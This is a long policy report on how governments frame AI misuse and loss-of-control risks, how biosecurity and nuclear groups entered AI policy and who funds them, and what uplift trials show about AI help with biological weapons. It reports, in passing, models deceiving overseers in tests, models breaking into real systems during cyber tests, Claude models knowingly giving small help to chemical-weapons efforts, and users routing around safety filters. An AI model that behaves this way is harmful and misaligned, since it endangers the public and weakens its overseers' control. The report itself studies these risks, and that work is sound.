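The American institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". As a standard of evidence, "demonstrable" doesn't separate misuse from loss of control very well. Nobody had demonstrated a biological attack with a chatbot's help, so the case for worrying about one rested on tests. By then researchers had also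 published laboratory tests in which models deceived their overseers.

A month later the Trump administration published its main statement of AI policy, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full. The plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks involving cyberattacks and CBRN or explosive weapons, and it put CAISI in charge of evaluating them. A separate section on biosecurity would require institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

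These parts of the plan don't mention loss of control, but the chapter on innovation discusses a closely related problem. It concedes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends that the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI, start a programme on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), "AI control systems" and robustness against attack, on the grounds that armed forces can't make full use of systems they can't predict. The plan doesn't define control, and a general who wants a reliable drone may mean something narrower by it than a researcher who fears deception, though some of the same research could serve both.

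The two senators who dealt with loss of control most directly were Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the hearing where Amodei spoke. Their bill of September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, and would fine those who deploy a system without submitting it at least $1 million a day. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario", "scheming behavior", weaponisation by adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure.

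### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials, and by June President Trump had signed an order on powerful models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing only for "advanced cyber capabilities". It does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control. Its section on crime tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

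Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". That release could come earlier than the public one, although PPC Land (2026) and others described the period as 30 days before public release. The period was 90 days in a previous draft, which the administration dropped after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

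PPC Land also considered the arrangement very similar to the Biden-era rule that Trump had revoked, but the two differ in important ways. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests, and it covered models based on how much computation was used to train them. Trump's order invites companies to hand over the model itself, covers models based on their capabilities, and expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

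Arms-control and defence analysts disagreed about how much had changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as signs of a more cautious stance. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), emphasised how much technology executives had delayed and softened the order. Ten days after signing it, the administration took the stricter step of using export controls against two of Anthropic's models, under powers separate from the order.

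The White House was still interested in biological risks, though the order did not mention them. Under agreements announced in May, several leading developers were already giving CAISI access to models before release, the consultancy EY notes. By August officials were trying to strengthen defences against biological attack after staff cuts early in Trump's second term had depleted the government's expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Officials completed the voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests cover anything other than hacking.

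### Nine documents side by side

The table gives each document's own words where they are short enough.

| Document | CBRN | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Easier CBRN weapons for "non-experts" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "biotechnology" | "cybersecurity" | "unintended issues of control" |
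| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework, April 2024 | Biological, chemical and nuclear threats | Cyber threats | Absent |
| White House National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | "biological and/or chemical weapons"; separate nuclear and radiological tests | "offensive cyber operations" | "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" |
| UK AI Security Institute announcement, February 2025 | "chemical and biological weapons" | "cyber-attacks" | Absent |
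| CAISI announcement, June 2025 | "biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | "cybersecurity" | Absent |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025, from AGORA | "CBRNE" weapons | "cyberattacks" | Not a listed risk; research on "AI control systems" |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | "weaponization", no particular weapon | Threats to "critical infrastructure" | "loss-of-control scenario" |
| White House executive order, June 2026 | Absent | "advanced cyber capabilities" | Absent |

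Cyberattack is the only danger that appears in all nine documents, if the bill's concern for critical infrastructure counts. Eight cover unconventional weapons, at least loosely. Four treat loss of control as a danger in its own right. Three of those are among the four documents from 2023 and 2024, and only one, a bill from two senators, is among the five since. Governments have kept misuse on their lists of dangers but largely dropped loss of control.

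The change of president explains some of this, but it doesn't directly explain Britain, where the same Labour government ran the institute under both names. Britain may have been following Washington. Three days before Kyle's announcement, both countries declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Some senators had also left loss of control out of the 2024 framework, well before Trump returned. The nine prominent documents are a small, hand-picked set, and a different choice would show a weaker trend. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

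The lists also don't measure how much work governments do on each risk. Britain's institute tested models for self-replication although its announcement had left the subject out, and the Action Plan recommended research on control without listing loss of control as a threat. Official names are an even worse guide to that work. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. For years the term had been used mainly by people who feared that machines would escape human control. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

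## Which biosecurity and nonproliferation organisations moved into AI policy after 2022?

Biosecurity specialists began publishing on AI in 2023, and by the end of that year they were meeting AI companies and testifying before Congress. Most of the nuclear specialists followed in 2025. These organisations knew things that AI companies generally did not, such as which pathogens could start a pandemic and how plutonium is protected from theft. In return they gained money, access to models before release and a much larger audience.

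### The biosecurity groups

In 2023, the biological programme of NTI, an organisation better known for its nuclear work, released *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, an early policy report on the subject, in London alongside the Bletchley summit. More than 30 people contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Casagrande and Esvelt, the two scientists behind the box of test tubes.

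The report distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. A chatbot could explain known dangers to someone with little training, while a design tool might help an expert create new ones. NTI warned of a possible global catastrophe but conceded that a novice with a chatbot would still lack money, premises, materials and tacit knowledge. It asked companies to test their models and control access to them, and asked governments to legally require checks on DNA orders.

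NTI also proposed and then set up an international forum, now called the AIxBio Global Forum after the field's shorthand for the intersection of AI and biology. At the first meeting, online in April 2024, NTI brought together Anthropic, Google DeepMind and experts from countries including China, India and Nigeria. One participant said that the benefits of AI would take investment but "the risks will come for free". In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, used the forum to start a working group on how to compare biological tests of AI models across China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI (2026) cautions in the group's overview that none of the tests "directly measure biological risk". Arms controllers have long used unofficial meetings like the forum's when governments are barely talking.

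The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has studied epidemics since the late 1990s, entered AI policy in November 2023. Its director, Tom Inglesby, testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the Center held a meeting of leading AI laboratories, officials and biosecurity experts. Its main contribution was to narrow the problem. The Center's *AIxBio* gives priority to two ways AI could lead to a pandemic: by making it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and by making it easier to create new pathogens.

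In April 2024 the Center joined NTI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University in advising a biotechnology commission set up by Congress. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked for mandatory tests of highly capable models before release, at least for pandemic risks. They wanted AI laboratories to look beyond agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. They expected such narrow rules to leave most research alone, but they also made the quite intrusive proposal that the federal government review potentially harmful algorithms before publication. That would revive the argument over the bird flu papers in a field where people often publish code within days.

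The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's briefing for Congress, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, called the present risks "low" and based its case for legislation on how quickly AI and biology were changing.

SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, specialised in designing tests. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, measures how well models handle virology problems. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in model documentation or risk policies. SecureBio also gave companies lists of dangerous biological topics so they could filter their training data. Its AI team tripled in 2025 and won a contract from CAISI, the American testing centre. SecureBio (2026) reports that it later won a second government contract, from the European Commission,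 as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI. Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that nobody yet knows how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks in general and isn't really a newcomer to AI policy, since its 2021 report *Future Proof* already covered both AI and biosecurity. In 2024 it asked the British government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, similar to aviation's system for reporting near misses.

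Harvard's initiative on "bioconvergence", its term for the merging of biology with AI, engineering and digital infrastructure, published its report in August 2026. The project leader, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, had been President Biden's homeland security adviser, and modelled the project on the late defence secretary Ash Carter's work on nuclear threat reduction in the early 1990s. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that new actors are gaining abilities once limited to state programmes, which challenges traditional deterrence. Its recommendations cover AI models, biological data and DNA orders, but more of its chapters deal with detecting an outbreak, tracing who caused it, responding and recovering. The field is small, and the same people appear repeatedly. Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, advised on this report and had also contributed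 to NTI's in 2023.

### Checking orders for DNA

Nearly all the biosecurity groups wanted stricter checks on synthetic DNA, a subject they had worked on well before chatbots. Scientists can order custom DNA sequences from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and refuses the order if they don't.

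This check is appealing because it works regardless of where the customer got the idea. A chatbot may give out a recipe, but somebody still has to obtain the ingredients. But as NTI pointed out, the check was largely voluntary in 2023, so an attacker could look for a supplier that didn't do it.

The Biden administration's framework of April 2024 told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but buyers without federal funding can still buy from companies that don't. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the law to require all providers and manufacturers to screen both orders and customers, and to require all buyers to use only those that do.

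AI may also make it easier for dangerous sequences to get past software that looks for similarity to known ones, because a design tool could propose a protein that acts like a known toxin but has a rather different sequence. NTI therefore recommended tools that predict what a sequence does. These are difficult to build because scientists have little data linking sequences to functions, a shortage that also limits the design tools. Screening also cannot stop someone who takes a pathogen from a laboratory, as prosecutors believed the sender of the anthrax letters had done.

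Those gaps are a reason to have other defences too, though these have their own problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes BioWatch, a federal programme to detect biological attacks on American cities. Harmless natural microbes often triggered false alarms, and people stopped trusting it.

### The nuclear specialists

The Federation's report came out of a roundtable of more than 50 experts that the Federation organised in June 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The subject was biology, although the Federation's roots are in nuclear arms control. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 dated from 2024 and had used models from 2022. The Federation suggested that the government build a team to quickly measure what new models add to a user's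 biological abilities. Other options in the report included stronger DNA screening and tighter limits on access to AI tools with riskier biological abilities.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation took up AI risks involving nuclear material. Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in California, founded the center in 2010. In 2025 it held workshops with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that the nuclear security and AI communities had previously had little contact.

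Much of the important information about nuclear weapons is secret, so the organisers avoided bomb design and asked how AI might help someone rob or sabotage a nuclear site. This choice also made sense because, according to Lackner and Kara, a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from public information, and its main obstacle is getting the material. The most closely guarded category of nuclear material starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent.

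The experts worried most about a model's ability to combine public documents. Licence applications, environmental studies, court records and satellite pictures each reveal a little about a site, and together they fill more pages than most attackers could read. A model might piece together the layout and even guess what officials had blacked out. This would help attackers choose a target and plan an attack, but it would help them less to carry it out, since they would probably still have to get past the fences and guards. Some participants doubted that the newest models added much, because older software could already sift large amounts of data.

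Lackner and Kara asked AI developers and nuclear experts to work out realistic scenarios together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* proposed tests that would not need classified information, and suggested that the nuclear industry think harder about what it publishes. It added that strengthening nuclear sites might be a better use of effort than focusing on what AI models can do. This conclusion suits the Forum's members, who sell AI models, but it does follow from the nuclear experts' view that nuclear material is harder to get than knowledge.

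The James Martin Center studied how AI could affect proliferation by states. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, models a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb and technologies that help others detect the effort. Herzog assumes that AI improves the first group along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off, while detection improves in steps. Whenever the weapons technologies get ahead of detection, outsiders become less certain that they would notice a secret programme. Herzog concludes that governments may have to control the enabling technologies as well as improve detection. The size of AI's effect is an assumption, so the simulations show only what would follow if it were correct.

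### Who paid

Most of the published funding sums come from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes a $16 million grant to the Center as the funder's largest biosecurity grant up to that point. Open Philanthropy gave the Center another $20.2 million in September 2019. A third grant, which the online database Longterm Wiki dates to March 2023, added $10 million over three years.

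Open Philanthropy gave NTI's biological programme $8 million over three years, and later another $7.8 million intended partly for safeguards on gene synthesis. SecureBio started with $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave it another $4 million for general support in 2024. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received a three-year grant of £4 million in August 2024. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* adds that the funder offered to match up to £3 million from other donors.

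More than $36 million of the Johns Hopkins money arrived before ChatGPT, and the grant descriptions mention pandemics and global catastrophes, so donors' excitement about chatbots did not lead the Center to take up catastrophic biology. But Open Philanthropy also had a large programme on the risks of advanced AI, and its grantees would have known of that interest. People also moved between the funder and its grantees. Jaime Yassif handled biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy in 2018, then joined NTI to run projects funded by a $1.9 million Open Philanthropy grant. She later co-wrote NTI's 2023 report on AI.

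Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* forecast more than $100 million in biosecurity grants for 2026. Among projects on AI and biology, it prioritised safeguards against misuse and tests convincing enough to "unambiguously prompt action" if a model failed them.

AI companies and bodies close to them also funded this work. The Frontier Model Forum funded the Vienna workshops and, through its AI Safety Fund, helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, according to its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. SecureBio licenses its tests to the companies whose models it evaluates.

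In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The aim is to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection, that a separate team with its own budget evaluates AI models, and that the foundation has no say over what it publishes. In April, while the application was pending, the evaluation team published serious criticisms of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is decent evidence of independence, though one case cannot rule out that SecureBio's criticism will gradually soften.

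In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published the best-known attack on this kind of funding. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and places them. Critics told him the network was drawing policymakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that licensing rules for powerful models would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. In December, he reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that it had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

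Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion that the fellows served a funder's agenda, and RAND defended its independence. Bordelon established who paid whom, and a funder that supports many of the experts in a small field can shape which questions they study without dictating the answers. But a funder's concern about a danger doesn't show that its grantees are wrong about it. Politico's main targets were Horizon and RAND. The case is weaker against Johns Hopkins or NTI, which had worked on biological threats before Open Philanthropy made its first grants to them.

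### Weapons only, or loss of control too?

Most of these organisations address only weapons risks. Lackner and Kara considered only how a model could help a malicious actor. They left out AI systems installed inside nuclear facilities, where a system that nobody could correct might do the most damage. The Frontier Model Forum set the same limits. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* covers catastrophic biological risk. Johns Hopkins includes accidents, such as a researcher creating a dangerous pathogen with an AI tool, but that researcher could still switch the tool off.

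The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has a wider remit, and Open Philanthropy's grant page, *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, lists its grant under both pandemics and advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute is also concerned with loss of control. In an open letter in March 2023, it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. But the report on biological risks that it funded at the Federation of American Scientists focuses on deliberate misuse, with some attention to accidental releases.

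Some biosecurity organisations have begun to consider threats from AI systems themselves as well as from people. Coefficient Giving now wants to stop "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring biological weapons, and a DNA supplier would have to check an order from any of the three. When SecureBio announced its detection grant, it noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It warned that biology could follow quickly, because models' scores in the two fields tend to rise together.

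## How much does AI help people make biological or chemical weapons?

AI models help people with no scientific training answer hard biology questions, and they help biologists write better plans. How much they help anyone in a laboratory is less clear. In the largest published laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the central tasks than novices with only the internet. Models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic now treats its best models as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

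### How an uplift trial works

Researchers give volunteers the same task and internet access, and randomly choose which of them may also use an AI model. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who picked AI might already be more skilled or determined. Graders then mark the results, ideally without knowing who had access to the model.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so in many trials volunteers write a plan instead, and experts grade it. This shows whether people can get useful information out of a model, though a plan that reads well may still fail in practice. In laboratory trials, volunteers do harmless work that requires similar skills. That is closer to the real problem, but it takes months, and companies have usually released better models by the time the results come out. The organisers also tend to supply the premises, equipment and materials, which a terrorist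 would have to find.

The cheapest method is to ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of experts, which requires no volunteers. Researchers can easily repeat this for every new model, but it measures what the model knows rather than what someone would manage to do with it.

Refusals complicate all of these methods, because when a model declines to answer, researchers are partly measuring its safeguards. Some researchers therefore test versions without the usual safeguards, which are closer to what someone could get by stealing a model's weights or modifying an open-weight model.

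### The trials of January 2024

RAND published the first well-known trial on 25 January 2024. Its 36 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, worked on plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference between those made with and without AI. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the trial may have understated how much relevant information the models contained.

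OpenAI published a larger trial six days later, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had some training. The biologists with AI used a research version of GPT-4 that was less inclined to refuse. On a ten-point scale, biologists with AI scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than biologists without it. Students with AI scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher than students without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. If the differences were real, AI helped the experts more than the students, although most public worry was about amateurs.

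A third trial that year, by Anthropic with 30 experts, also found no significant uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies. Trials this small can easily miss a moderate effect, so their results are better evidence against a very large one.

In August 2024, CNAS reviewed the subject for national-security readers and judged that AI's effects on biological risk had so far been "marginal", though it thought the theoretical potential was very large. It cited both January trials and named four developments to watch. Better experimental instructions from chatbots, and automated laboratories that run experiments for customers, would mainly help people who lack skill. Research into why some people are genetically susceptible to a disease, and the precise engineering of viruses, would mainly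 help advanced programmes. "Marginal" was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but all of it came from models that are now very old.

### Written tests since 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work. The virologists answered questions in their own specialties. However, the test did not involve a novice trying to use the model's answers.

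*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

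On three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, the novices with AI also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were apparently not getting the best out of the models.

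Anthropic found a similar pattern when it asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by participants with Claude Opus 4, its best model in May 2025, scored 2.53 times as high as those by participants with only the internet. Plans by participants with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In 2026 the company tested biologists with PhDs for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a document describing how it evaluated the model. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference. Even the best plans had flaws that kept graders from calling them fully viable.

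### The laboratory trial of 2025

Unlike those volunteers, participants in a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, had to make something. One of the trial's co-authors wrote in a post for METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, that it was unclear how far the models' high scores on written tests would translate into practical help for novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI, and they had to work out for themselves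 which materials to request.

Half the volunteers could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three central tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

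The AI group did somewhat better on most of the other measures. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI, and they tended to finish the task about six days sooner. They also got further through the intermediate steps. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

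The trial could not narrow this down because so few people finished. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial, including biosecurity specialists, virologists and forecasters with strong records. On average, respondents expected 27 per cent of participants to finish with AI and 12 per cent without it. At the completion rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

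The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, was one of the trial's two named funders. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, were too small to add much evidence.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

This is partly because experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone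 do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the volunteers' conversations and notebooks and found that the AI models had often given bad advice. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for the old argument that tacit knowledge is the real barrier to making biological weapons. The clearest example was the task of joining pieces of DNA, which began with a choice that volunteers could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly but only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory, which would mean that most failures happened during the lab work.

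The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate in the lab was about 41 per cent rather than 21. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Their reanalysis suggests a new trial could find more uplift, but it doesn't establish how much, because nobody in it followed the newer models' advice in a laboratory.

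Others at SecureBio dispute how much protection inexperience offers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, but that the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The 2025 trial partly supports this. More than half of the volunteers without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the organisers had expected to be much harder. Yet after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, only about one person in seventeen had completed the central tasks, which were simpler than a real project.

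The written evidence has grown stronger since then, but the laboratory evidence still lags behind. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that newer models answer biology questions better but still struggle to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The AI company Reflection is running laboratory trials for its more capable models, but so far *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes only a small planning trial of the company's Beam model, in which novices had five hours and the result was not statistically significant.

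Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rather than with the internet. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, since an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead. But a finding of little uplift over Kimi K3 would be less reassuring than it sounds, because both models could be dangerous.

### What the companies decided

AI companies added safeguards before the laboratory results were available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), partly because of its planning trials with novices. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological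 harm.

Anthropic lists the main parts of ASL-3 in a risk report. Automated filters check conversations as they happen, and other systems look for suspicious patterns afterwards. The company also controls who has access, pays people who find ways round the safeguards, and protects the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 is higher and concerns new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

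Anthropic then revised the CB-2 threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), which makes judgements before and after the change harder to compare. In September the company concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 still could not replace rare experts. Outside reviewers have urged it to develop new CB-2 tests with independent organisations and to run larger trials with people.

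These are a company's judgements about its own products, and it might exaggerate a danger to make its models sound impressive or play it down to sell them more widely. The safeguards have a commercial cost, which is some evidence that the concern is sincere. When the public version of the model, Fable 5, came out in June, it passed risky biology questions to a less capable model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it did this so often with harmless questions that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85 per cent in August. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

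Amodei warned the Senate that AI might supply every missing piece by July 2026. CB-1 is a weaker claim, since a model can help significantly and still leave gaps. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's forecast, because the largest laboratory trial used models from a year before the deadline.

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national-security experts in 2026, and 70 per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that these experts worried more about pandemics than about chemical attacks.

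Researchers have studied chemical weapons much less, and the published trials with volunteers have mostly concerned biology. Danzig's comparison of the two suggests that written advice may help most with chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe. Some of the public evidence concerns whether a model will help rather than how capable it is. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on computer-use tasks, both sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Anthropic did not claim that this help would have determined whether such an effort succeeded.

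### Trained teams and states

A novice needs help with almost everything, but a trained team already has laboratory skills and can spot a bad answer. AI is more likely to save such a team time or suggest something it would not have tried. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with even some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials with PhD biologists also suggest that training helps people gain more from AI, but they tested only written work. The published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, so they provide little evidence about the people Anthropic says its strongest model could help.

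Specialised design models matter most to such teams. In August 2026, a Stanford team announced that it had used generative AI to design a virus unlike any found in nature, Bettelheim and Owens report. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute had described related work in a September 2025 preprint. They designed viruses that infect only bacteria, tested about 300 designs, and found that 16 worked. The underlying model's developers had excluded viruses that infect people from its original training data.

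That work showed that AI can design a complete working virus, which was speculation when CNAS wrote in 2024. It did not show that a novice could do the same, since specialists chose the designs, then built and tested them. Success with viruses that attack bacteria also does not mean that a model could make a human disease worse, because the biology of how a disease spreads between people is far more complicated and scientists have much less data on it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, accepts that there is still time and wants governments to use it to build several layers of defence.

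States are the most likely users of this kind of help. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites in explaining its safeguards, US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. A state with a working programme doesn't need a chatbot to teach it basic techniques, and it may not want a weapon it can't control. AI could make these weapons more appealing to states if it made them more precise, but this is still conjecture.

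### What Anthropic found among its users

Trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to. There is much less evidence about what people attempt on their own. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to make such evidence public.

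The users in the five cases were working scientists, most with links to state institutions or funding. None of the cases was a terrorist plot, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the users intended harm. It withheld the names of the countries, institutions and techniques. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat-intelligence team, told The New York Times that users don't announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody.

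In one case, scientists used Claude through a platform that concealed their location, because Anthropic does not offer its service where they work. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, research the scientists planned to do at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days and set the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

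Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help those models gave to be mostly clerical. A third user got much more help from Opus 5, a far stronger model, which drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

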